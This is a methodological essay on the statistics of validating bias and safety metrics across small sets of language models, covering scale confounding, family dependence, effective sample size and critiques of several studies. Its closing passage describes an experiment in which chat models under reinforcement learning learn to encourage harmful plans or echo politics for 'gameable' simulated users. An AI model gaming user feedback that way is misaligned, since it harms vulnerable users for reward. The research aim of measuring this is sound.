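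They also tested a version of the dimension based on changes in the network's loss, and suggest it may be the better measure because its partial correlations more often remained significant. On the housing-price task, however, seven of its eight significant partial correlations are negative, some as strong as −0.82, although the raw correlations were 0.67 and 0.78. The theory predicts positive correlations, so these negative results should count against the measure.

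The team ran another test that does not assume a straight line. It shuffles results only among networks trained with identical settings and checks whether the dimension and the gap are still related. For the loss-based dimension in seven-layer digit networks, the two methods disagree:

| Batch size | Partial rho given learning rate | p-value of the partial rho | p-value when shuffling within identical settings |
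|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 76 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 121 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 166 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 211 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

At the four larger batch sizes, the partial correlation indicates a remaining relationship, but the shuffling test finds none among networks with the same learning rate. A curved effect of learning rate would explain this. Or the shuffling test may have less power, since it has only ten networks at each learning rate.

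If a metric's relationship with scale is curved, a researcher can fit a curve instead of a line, but each added bend uses up a degree of freedom. This matters little when there are many observations. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed language models through fine-tuning and tested whether accuracy on one unfamiliar test set correlates with accuracy on another, after controlling for accuracy on the familiar test set. Flexible curves and straight lines gave similar results. However, the partial correlation for a given pair of test sets could be positive in one model and negative in another, even within the same family. With twelve base models, a researcher can do little more than plot the residuals against compute and look for a bend.

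### Adjusting away a real effect

All of these problems can arise even when the researcher is right to adjust. But if a disposition affects the outcome through the control, as persistence does through capability in the previous section's example, adjusting removes real signal.

Suppose persistence affects a harmful outcome only through capability, a metric of persistence correlates with capability at 0.8, and capability correlates with the outcome at 0.7. The metric then correlates with the outcome at 0.56, but their partial correlation given capability is zero, even though the metric measures a cause of the outcome.

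If persistence also has a direct effect, the adjustment removes only part of the signal. For example, if the direct effect is 0.3 and the effect of capability is 0.4 (both in standard deviations), the raw correlation is 0.62 and the partial correlation is 0.23.

If capability were instead a common cause of the metric and the outcome, with the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, the raw correlation would again be 0.56 and the partial correlation would again be zero, so these correlations alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations.

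### Metrics that nearly duplicate scale

When a metric follows scale closely, the adjusted correlation depends on the metric's small deviations from that trend. In the twelve-model example, only 16% of the variance in the metric's ranks is independent of compute, so minor errors can change the result.

Estimates of training compute are often too rough to order two similar models with confidence. Swapping the neighboring compute ranks of A large and B large changes the metric's correlation with compute only from 0.92 to 0.89, but it changes the partial correlation from −0.29 to −0.05. Across all eleven possible swaps of neighbors, the partial correlation ranges from −0.36 to −0.05.

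Correcting for measurement error is even riskier. If 5% of the variance in the compute ranks were noise, the corrected partial correlation would be −0.61. If 10% were noise, it would be −1.26, which is impossible for a correlation. Three correlations estimated from twelve models have too much sampling error for such a correction.

The sample contains too few models that score unusually high or low for their size, and no choice of formula can make up for that. Adding models with similar compute but very different metric scores would help much more than adding another very small model and another very large one.

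### Too few controls and too many

Base models differ in data, architecture and release date as well as scale, and a researcher might want to adjust for all of these. Research on generalization in image classifiers has tested the limits of this kind of adjustment, using far more networks than the number of base models anyone could study.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 networks using three options for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate. They tested how well about 40 measures, taken from the network or its training, predicted the generalization gap. They also imagined a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but guesses at random between networks of equal depth. Its Kendall's tau with the gap would be 0.362, high enough to look useful. When they compared only networks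 that differ in one setting, and averaged over the seven settings, tau fell to 0.11. The invented metric has the same weakness, except that it tracks size tier instead of depth.

The team then used conditional mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the higher measure and which had the larger gap. The statistic is how much information the first comparison gives about the second when certain settings are known, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They scored each measure by the statistic's lowest value across every choice of up to two known settings.

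A measure based on the largest singular values of the network's layers had a value of at least 0.20 when any single setting other than depth was known, but 0.08 when depth was known, so most of its information was about depth. One measure of sharpness, which reflects how far the weights can move before training errors rise, did better, and its lowest value was 0.054, about the same as that of the true gap with moderate random noise added.

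Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that fixing two settings is not enough, because any others that influence both the measure and the gap can still produce a relationship between them. Fixing all seven does not work either. The settings then describe each network completely, which leaves no differences to learn from, so the statistic falls to zero for every measure, including one that explains the gap.

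In a study of twelve base models, n − 3 − k is zero with nine controls, and the interval formula breaks down. Compute, release date and a few indicators for family and architecture would come close to identifying each model, even though they number well under nine.

Dziugaite and colleagues prefer to change one setting at a time and judge a measure by its worst case instead of its average. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings and discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed by no more than noise. Each of their 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction every time. This standard is severe, since one failure among many comparisons is enough to fail a measure. On one of the two image collections, many measures were nearly always right in 90% of the comparisons. But a developer choosing between two particular base models faces a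 single comparison, not an average over thousands, so it matters whether the failures occur mostly in recognizable cases, such as changes of depth.

### When the choice of control decides the verdict

Researchers can usually justify several different controls, and the result can depend considerably on which one they choose. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tried to predict how well a *steering vector*, a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior, works. One predictor, an estimate of how many dimensions the relevant activations occupy, had a Pearson correlation with success of 0.33 after controlling for the vector's dataset, but only 0.07 after controlling for the model's layer. A simpler predictor, the separation between two groups of activations relative to the spread within them, had a correlation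 with success of 0.74 whichever control was used. This consistency is reassuring, although Bhattarai and Alhanai note that an unknown third variable could still explain the correlation.

Controls can also strengthen a correlation. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked which models make the same mistakes. For each of the 703 pairs among 38 models, they compressed the two models' answers to open-ended prompts to estimate how differently the models organize text. They also measured how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, corrected for chance. Capability could confound this comparison through the pair's average accuracy (the level) and through the difference between the two models' accuracies (the gap).

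| Controls | Average partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | −0.037 |
| Capability level and gap | −0.148 |
| Capability level and gap, and similarity of meaning | −0.216 |

When the gap is the only control, models that write differently seem hardly less likely to fail together. Controlling for the level as well makes the estimate four times as large. The form of the adjustment matters as much as the choice of variables. A linear control for raw accuracy gives −0.026, a quadratic control −0.110, and a rank-based control −0.143. Tieman and Markou argue that the data support the rank-based control, which is plausible if the effect of accuracy is curved. A team that tried only the linear control would probably have reported no relationship.

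The final estimate is −0.216, with a published 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and the estimates for all ten benchmarks are negative. That interval treats the benchmarks as the sample and keeps the same 38 models. Tieman and Markou also calculated an interval for each benchmark by resampling whole models, to account for each model appearing in 37 pairs. Only four of those ten intervals exclude zero. The narrow published interval therefore shows that the result is consistent across benchmarks for these 38 models, but it leaves out uncertainty about how other models would behave.

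## Families of models that share data, architecture and laboratory

If the models in a family behave alike because they learned from the same text, three of them provide less information than three unrelated models would, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

### How alike related models are

Relatedness is visible in the outputs of language models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They gave each model 128 truncated texts, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of samples in which two models produce a given continuation of a given text, the similarity of the models is

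S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

where the sums run over all texts and continuations. S is 1 if the models continue every text in the same way and 0 if their continuations never match. The negative logarithm of S serves as a distance, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a family tree. For five models of the Mistral family whose history is public, the tree had the same branches as the real one. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees largely recovered the known families.

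Yax and colleagues also predicted benchmark scores from these distances. They tested each prediction on a family they had left out entirely, because scores can be highly correlated within a family.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured similarity by how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across all pairs of 349 models on a public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Other things equal, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture.

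Models from different companies also resemble each other. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement between two models by only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Adjusting for capability may remove some of this dependence, but it would not remove the part that comes from a shared developer.

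These studies compare individual answers, whereas a validation study uses one score per model. Two models can share many errors and still differ in how often they choose a misaligned option, so a researcher has to measure how similar models in the same family are on both the metric and the outcome.

It can also be unclear which models belong to the same family. A developer may start from another company's weights or use *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Developers also draw on much of the same public web text. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Grouping models by developer would treat these two as independent.

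The way outcomes are measured can also make models in the same family look more alike. Many safety evaluations use a language model to grade answers, and Goel and colleagues found that such judges favor models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. If a safety judge has a similar bias and comes from one of the tested families, it will shift all of that family's outcomes in the same direction.

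### The effective number of models

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike the members of a family are on one variable. It is the correlation between two models drawn at random from the same family. An ICC of 0 means that relatives are no more alike than strangers, and an ICC of 1 means that all members of a family have the same score. For families of m models,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

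where W is the average variance within families and B is m times the variance of the family averages.

The metric and the outcome each have an ICC, and the uncertainty of their correlation depends on both. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give the relevant variance for brain-scan signals, in which each measurement resembles those just before and after it. When the two variables are unrelated to each other, it is

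Var(r) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ

For base models, aᵢⱼ is the correlation between models i and j on the metric, and bᵢⱼ is their correlation on the outcome. If all the models are independent, only the n terms that pair a model with itself remain. Each of these equals 1, so the variance is 1/n. In families of m, every model also has m − 1 relatives, and each of them adds the product of the two ICCs. The variance becomes

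Var(r) = [1 + (m − 1) × ICC of metric × ICC of outcome] / n

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent models would give:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC of metric × ICC of outcome]

In *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes*, Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989) proposed an effective sample size of this kind for comparing two maps in which neighboring places resemble each other.

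| Twelve models in four families of three | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Both ICCs 0 | 12.0 |
| Metric 0.8, outcome 0 | 12.0 |
| Both ICCs 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Both ICCs 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Both ICCs 1 | 4.0 |

Models from the same family provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models only if they are alike in both the metric and the outcome. If they have similar metric values but their outcomes vary independently, a chance match between metric and outcome in one model does not make a match in its relatives more likely.

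With both ICCs at 0.8, a Pearson correlation would have to reach about 0.86 to be significant, compared with 0.58 for twelve independent models. An observed rho of 0.71 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.51 to 0.98 instead of 0.16 to 0.93. These figures are approximate because the variance formula assumes that the true correlation is zero. It also doesn't account for estimating the column averages from the same data, but this makes little difference here. The test in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* calculates the effective number as one plus the inverse of the variance. With a variance that allows for the estimated averages, this effective number is also 5.3.

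Adding more sizes from the same four families would help very little. With both ICCs at 0.8, forty models, ten from each family, have an effective number of 5.9, and adding more models from those families could not raise it above 6.25. Twelve models from twelve different families would have an effective number of 12.

Estimating the ICCs is difficult with so few families. In the twelve-model example, the ICC of the raw ranks is −0.23 for the metric and −0.48 for the outcome. Both are negative because every family has a small, a medium and a large model, so size makes models in the same family differ more than random pairs do. After adjustment for compute, the ICCs are close to zero, at −0.06 and −0.01, but each has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. These intervals are too wide to tell whether family membership matters, or whether the twelve models provide as much information as twelve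 independent ones or only five.

### Correlations between and within families

A correlation across all models combines two relationships that may be unrelated. The between-family correlation compares family averages. The within-family correlation compares each model's deviation from its family average on the metric with its deviation on the outcome. The following example uses three invented families, P, Q and R, with misaligned-choice rates in percent.

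| Family | Metric | Outcome | Average metric | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 15, 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Q | 30, 40, 50 | 40, 35, 30 | 40 | 35 |
| R | 50, 60, 70 | 60, 55, 50 | 60 | 55 |

The correlation is 1 between families and −1 within them. Pooling all nine models gives a correlation of 0.76, because most of the variation is between families. A regulator could use this metric to identify the developer with the worst models, but a developer who used it to choose among its own models would always pick the worst one. The nine models are equivalent to only 3.6 independent models.

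In a real example from linguistics, Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, reexamined an earlier finding that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities was 0.39. When Jäger fitted a model that separated the two levels, the correlation was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. Families with more speakers per language tend to have more distinct sounds per language, but among related languages the relationship disappears or slightly reverses.

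In the twelve-model example, by contrast, almost all of the overall rho of 0.71 comes from differences within families. The within-family correlation is 0.75, and the metric correctly orders 11 of the 12 pairs of models from the same family. The between-family correlation of the average ranks is 0.63, but it adds almost nothing to the overall rho because the family averages differ so little.

The metric orders 11 of the 12 pairs of related models correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The metric rises with size in every family, so parameter count gives exactly the same order. Relatives share their data and training recipe, so controlling for family removes differences between developers, but it leaves the effect of scale. Adjusting for both family and compute rank changes the correlation from 0.75 to −0.46, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.40.

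Released model families often have only one base model per size, so they don't allow a comparison between models of the same size trained on different data, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget has to make.

### Corrections that need more families

*Cluster-robust standard errors* are the usual correction in economics, where a cluster is a group of related observations such as a village or an industry. The method sums the contributions to the slope's error within each cluster before squaring the total, so errors in the same direction count in full. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) recommends this method when there are many clusters. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum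 of about 50 clusters. It also cites false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for tests on 11 to 20 models, with each model as a cluster.

With four clusters, the cluster-robust standard error can be badly misleading. In the twelve-model example, a regression of outcome rank on metric rank has a slope of 0.71 and an ordinary standard error of 0.22. The cluster-robust standard error is 0.08, even with the usual small-sample correction, so a method meant to make the analysis more cautious makes the metric look far more reliable. This is partly because each family spans all three sizes, which lets errors cancel within it. But the standard error is estimated from just four family totals, which must sum to zero.

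The *wild cluster bootstrap* was designed to work better with few clusters. The researcher first fits a model in which the metric has no effect, then creates artificial outcomes by randomly keeping or reversing the signs of the residuals, making the same choice for all members of a family. The test statistic is recalculated each time. Four families allow only 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns. Keeping every sign reproduces the observed statistic and reversing every sign gives the same value with the opposite sign, so a two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. Multipliers other than 1 and −1 produce more patterns but add no information about other families. MacKinnon (2026) reviews the many variants of cluster-robust inference in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference* and concludes that none is reliable in every case.

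A *mixed-effects model* treats each family's deviation from the overall average as a random draw and estimates the variance of these deviations. With four families, that estimate rests on four averages. In the twelve-model example, the estimated variance is zero because the family averages differ by less than chance alone would produce. The mixed-effects model then gives the same answer as a regression that ignores families, although the data are too sparse to show that families can be ignored.

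### Bias scores from 131 image-and-text encoders

A large data set does not help if the random effects describe the wrong groups. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 131 CLIP models, which place images and text in a shared internal space. They gave each model 26 tests of how closely it associates groups, such as women and men or flowers and insects, with pleasant or unpleasant concepts. They then used a mixed-effects regression to relate the 3,406 scores to each model's training data, architecture and size.

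Training data had the clearest effect. Models trained on data filtered by a neural network scored 0.61 higher on the standardized bias scale than models trained on CC12M, a data set from which the developers had removed some references to people's names and social groups. Neither architecture nor parameter count had a significant effect. If a metric behaves like these scores, models trained on the same data may be more alike than models with the same architecture, so data would be a better basis for defining families.

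The random effects in this regression represent combinations of test type and input type. They account for some tests giving higher scores than others, but none represents the individual model, so the regression treats a model's 26 scores as if they came from 26 models, which is pseudoreplication. Training data is the same for all 26 scores from a model, so its ICC is 1. If the remaining errors in those scores had an ICC of just 0.1, then by the effective-number formula the variance of the estimated data effects would be about 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5 times as large as the regression assumes, and their standard errors nearly twice as large. The largest effects might well survive this correction, but the published intervals don't include it.

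Ghate and colleagues also correlated bias with performance on image tasks, this time using one row per model but not adjusting for families. The significant correlations ranged from −0.51 to 0.82. The 131 models were trained on only 26 data sets. If the effective sample size were 26, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.39 in absolute value to be significant. Most of the correlations for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons would easily remain significant, as would the gender correlation of −0.51. The other gender correlation, −0.27, and the race correlation, 0.35, would not.

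### Shuffling families and shuffling within them

Permutation tests do not require a variance estimate, but the researcher has to decide what to shuffle. A whole-family test keeps each family's outcomes together, in order of size, and reassigns the sets among the families. A within-family test leaves every outcome in its family and shuffles it only among relatives. For families of three models, the number of possible arrangements is:

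| Families | Whole-family arrangements | Smallest two-sided p | Within-family arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 216 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 7,776 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 46,656 |

A whole-family test can never give a significant two-sided result with four families. With five, the result is significant only if the actual arrangement is among the few most extreme of the 120 possible arrangements. The test also requires families with the same number of models, because three outcomes cannot be assigned to a family of five models.

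The whole-family test is still informative for the twelve-model example. All 24 arrangements give a rho between 0.66 and 0.92, and 17 of them, including the actual one, give at least 0.71, so the one-sided p-value is 17/24, or 0.71. Rho stays high when families swap outcomes because each model still receives the outcome of a model of similar size, so the metric would have appeared valid for any of the four families even with another family's outcomes.

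In the within-family test, by contrast, only 4 of the 1,296 arrangements produce a rho of 0.71 or more, for a one-sided p-value of 0.003. This is good evidence that the metric and the outcome are related within families, but the shuffling also removes the relationship between outcome and size. Replacing the metric with size tier gives the same p-value. A within-family test therefore does not support the claim that a metric works at a fixed scale unless the analysis also controls for scale.

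### Family trees in biology and linguistics

Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species. Two species may both have large brains and long lives because their common ancestor did, so counting them as two independent cases overstates the evidence. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences that arose after lineages split. The difference between two sister species reflects only their separate evolution, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. *Phylogenetic regression* generalizes this idea by using the whole family tree to determine how strongly the errors for any two species should correlate.

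Languages also resemble one another through common descent or contact, which linguists call *Galton's problem*. According to Jäger and Wahle's *Phylogenetic typology* (2021), researchers at first sampled one language from each family, which discards most of the data. Many later turned to mixed-effects models with a random effect for each family. Jäger objects that these models treat Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese, because all three are Indo-European, and assume that the members of a young family are no more alike than those of a family that split up over 10,000 years ago.

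A tree with branch lengths avoids both assumptions. In the model that Jäger uses, a trait drifts at random along each branch but is also pulled back toward a long-run average. The correlation between two languages is then

e^(−λt)

where t is the length of the path between them on the tree and λ is how quickly the trait returns to its average. Applied to language models, this would replace the single ICC with a separate correlation for each pair, and the variance formula of Afyouni and colleagues accepts such values directly. Suppose both ICCs in the twelve-model example were 0.8 and family B had been partly distilled from family A, so that their models correlated at 0.4 on both variables. The effective number would fall from 5.3 to 4.8.

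The trees that Yax and colleagues inferred could in principle supply these correlations, but the analogy with descent is loose. A language model can take its weights from one model, its fine-tuning examples from another and its web text from the same sources as other models, which a branching tree cannot represent. The small and large models of a family usually do not descend from each other. Using the tree could also be circular if it is inferred from the same kind of behavior that the metric measures. Jäger limits that risk by building a tree of languages from basic vocabulary and using it to study their other features. A researcher could likewise build a tree of models from text unrelated to safety.

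The larger obstacle is the small number of lineages. Jäger and Wahle had 1,626 languages from 175 lineages, 81 of which were represented by a single language. A dozen base models from four families provide too little independent evidence, even with a tree that describes how the models are related.

### Twenty-one multilingual models from five families

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) combined several of these methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. Their study was designed much like a validation of base-model safety metrics, although its outcome was a capability. They measured how far 21 base models represent different languages in a shared internal form. Then they fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. The outcome, which they call transfer, was average accuracy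 in those languages.

The study compared four metrics of sharing between languages. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how often a word fragment's nearest neighbors in the model's internal space come from other languages. Average neuron correlation (ANC) measures whether individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two languages' representations. Dominance is the share of word fragments that fit another language's cluster better than their own.

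| Metric | Rho with transfer | Partial rho given log parameter count | Within-family p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

ANC and ILO look almost equally good except when tested within model families. ANC's correlation of 0.84 seems to come mainly from differences between families, while ILO also tracks transfer among models in the same family. Holmström and colleagues conclude that only ILO's association remains after controlling for size, family and variation between tasks, and they recommend it as the main metric of sharing.

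However, they applied the controls for size and family separately. The within-family test holds the developer roughly constant but not size, and they note that larger models in most families have more sharing and better transfer. ILO could therefore pass this test for the same reason the invented metric does. The partial correlation holds parameter count constant but not family or training compute. According to the paper, Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion, a 200-fold difference that parameter count does not reflect. Qwen3 also scores much higher than OPT on both ILO and transfer.

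ILO's within-family p-value of 0.014 would also narrowly miss the threshold under Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of four p-values to be below 0.0125. Holmström and colleagues did correct the separate tests for each task, and ILO and ANC both passed on all five.

They acknowledge that the effective sample for comparisons between families is closer to five than to 21. With only five independent models, even a rho of 0.90 would not be significant. Linguists' oldest remedy, taking one member of each family, gives a similar answer. The paper's main table includes one model of 3 to 8 billion parameters from each family:

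| Model | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Rho for these five is 0.80, with an exact two-sided p-value of 0.13. Even the count of five families is debatable, because OPT and XGLM both come from Meta.

Twenty-one models would be enough to control for family and size together. Four family indicators and log parameter count make five controls, which leaves n − 3 − k at 13, more than the 9 available for a raw correlation among twelve independent models. SmolLM3 would drop out, because a family with one model has no within-family differences. The result would show whether ILO predicts transfer within families beyond what model size predicts, but only for the four remaining families.

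## What published tests of upstream measurements found

Holmström and colleagues used 21 base models. Studies that relate a measurement of bias or safety to later behavior usually use fewer, and many of them correlate across modified copies of one model, or across occupations or questions within a model. These correlations can be informative, but only a correlation across separately pretrained models tests whether a metric ranks models correctly.

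### Debiased and overbiased copies of one embedding

Research on social bias has the longest record of such tests. Before large language models, most language software started from a *word embedding*, which gives each word a vector so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Developers trained the embedding on a large body of text and then built an application on it, much as developers now train a base model and then post-train it.

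The most common metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two sets of target words, T₁ and T₂, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A₁ and A₂, such as male words and female words. For each target word t, it compares the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) with each attribute set:

s(t) = mean cos(t, A₁) − mean cos(t, A₂)

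WEAT = (mean of s over T₁ − mean of s over T₂) / standard deviation of s over all target words

In this example, a positive value means that career words are more closely associated with male words than family words are.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in two kinds of application. The first was coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. Its bias was the difference in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them, using a test set called WinoBias. The second was hate speech detection, where bias was the difference in precision or recall between groups of targets, such as men and women. (Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the detector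 flags.)

To get enough data points, the team made biased and debiased versions of each embedding, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving words around in the finished embedding. The team calculated 32 correlations across combinations of embedding algorithm (word2vec or fastText), task, word list and bias measure. The clearest positive correlations were for coreference with word2vec. Coreference with fastText showed no significant correlation, and Spanish hate speech detection showed no positive correlation for gender under any conditions.

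In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was moderately positive among embeddings modified after training and moderately negative among embeddings modified before training. Pooling the two groups hid both relationships, and pooling model families can have the same effect.

Each correlation covers versions of one embedding algorithm trained on one body of text, so it rests on a single pretrained model. This design holds architecture and training data nearly constant, which removes most confounding by scale. It tests whether changing an embedding's WEAT score also changes the outcome, and the results support the team's conclusion that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing. They are weaker evidence on whether WEAT can rank separately developed embeddings. Results for the unmodified embeddings suggest that algorithms can differ widely. On English tweets,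 the fastText detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while the word2vec detector's was 4 points lower.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the metric and the outcome had measured different biases. For example, one standard word list concerns mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding and took the words for WEAT from each application's test data.

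| Outcome | Rho with standard word lists | Rho with matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gender bias in hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Racial bias in hate speech detection | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The striking improvement for coreference may not come only from better measurement. Katô and Miyao also used an expanded version of each word list to make the biased and debiased embeddings, so the two columns differ in their embeddings as well as their version of WEAT. Modifying the embeddings with the standard lists may have barely changed the vectors for the occupations in WinoBias, leaving little variation for any metric to predict. Calculating both versions of WEAT on the same 45 embeddings would separate the two explanations.

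The matched test also comes close to training on the test. The modification moves "physician" toward "he" or "she", WEAT measures that distance, and WinoBias tests whether the application links those words. The correlation of 0.91 shows that the change carries through to the application, but it doesn't show that WEAT would detect a bias that arose in some other way. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the application's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still about 10 points higher on stereotypical sentences.

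For hate speech detection, Katô and Miyao conclude that there is little or no correlation. They had predicted that stronger associations would push the gaps in precision and recall in opposite directions, and they consider the results a poor match. But with matched words, all eight of WEAT's correlations with those gaps have the predicted sign. Precision and recall usually trade off against each other, so these correlations are not independent, but the pattern is compatible with a weak real effect.

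### One pretrained encoder, or five

In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), Orgad and Belinkov measured compression, a metric that reflects how easily another program can extract gender from a classifier's internal representations. They changed only the text on which they measured it. The classifiers predict a person's occupation from a short biography, and all are based on the pretrained model RoBERTa. Each was fine-tuned on the original dataset, one of two versions balanced by gender, or a version without explicit gender words.

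Compression measured on the biographies accounted for 57% of the variance in one measure of the classifiers' bias (r² = 0.567), while compression measured on WinoBias sentences accounted for 2.5%. The absolute correlations were about 0.75 and 0.16. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the choice of test text matters, at least for these classifiers.

The study does not show that compression can predict bias before fine-tuning. Every classifier started from the same pretrained weights and would have had the same compression at that point, so compression must have been measured after fine-tuning. There is again only one distinct pretrained model, and most of the variation comes from the four fine-tuning treatments.

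In another analysis in the same paper, Orgad and Belinkov calculated the gap in precision between men and women for each occupation and correlated it with the share of women in that occupation in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set. On test sets with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method. These correlations compare occupations within one fine-tuned model, so they cannot show whether another model would be more biased.

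In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared only five pretrained models: RoBERTa and four versions of BERT, including a smaller model distilled from BERT. They calculated several bias metrics for each model, fine-tuned all five to predict occupations from biographies, and correlated the metrics with the bias of the fine-tuned models. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with that bias, while CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, correlated less.

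With five independent models, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant, and an observed correlation of zero is compatible with any true value between −0.88 and 0.88. These data therefore cannot support either the team's cautious recommendation of the WEAT variant or its broader statement that current metrics do not correlate with unfair outcomes. The team did not control for model size, and including four related versions of BERT probably reduces the effective number of models further.

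Most of the correlations were negative, which is also puzzling. Delobelle and colleagues say they expected this because a higher outcome score means more bias. But a negative correlation would make sense only if higher metric scores meant less bias, and on association tests such as WEAT a higher score ordinarily means a stronger stereotype.

Most of the paper's other correlations compare versions of the metrics, using 20 random subsets of occupations as data points. They are good evidence that small changes in wording can alter a bias score. For example, some supposedly neutral sentence templates gave negatively correlated results. But these correlations measure only how consistent the metrics are with one another, not how well they predict later behavior.

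Katô and Miyao describe a larger comparison by Cao and colleagues (2022), who correlated bias metrics with outcomes across 19 pretrained language models and also found that matching the metric to the outcome mattered. Katô and Miyao object that none of these models had been debiased, so the data might not cover a wide enough range of bias. The objection is fair if the goal is to test a debiasing method, but for someone choosing among released models, the natural differences between 19 models are more relevant than artificial differences between 45 copies of one model.

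### Eleven chat models under reinforcement learning

The closest safety study used chat models instead of base models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) gave 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters further reinforcement learning that could reward harmful behavior. They then tested whether measurements taken before this training predicted which models would become most harmful. Five of the models are Qwen1.5 models, three are Llama, two are Gemma and one is Yi.

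Each model was trained in three simulated environments, where another language model predicted how satisfied a user would be with each response. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, users ask a general assistant whether they should start a harmful habit. In Political QA, users ask for the model's views on political topics. Half the users in each environment are "gameable", meaning they reward the model for encouraging harmful plans or agreeing with their politics. The outcome is how much more harmful or politically slanted the model's responses are to gameable users than to others, measured when that gap is largest during training.

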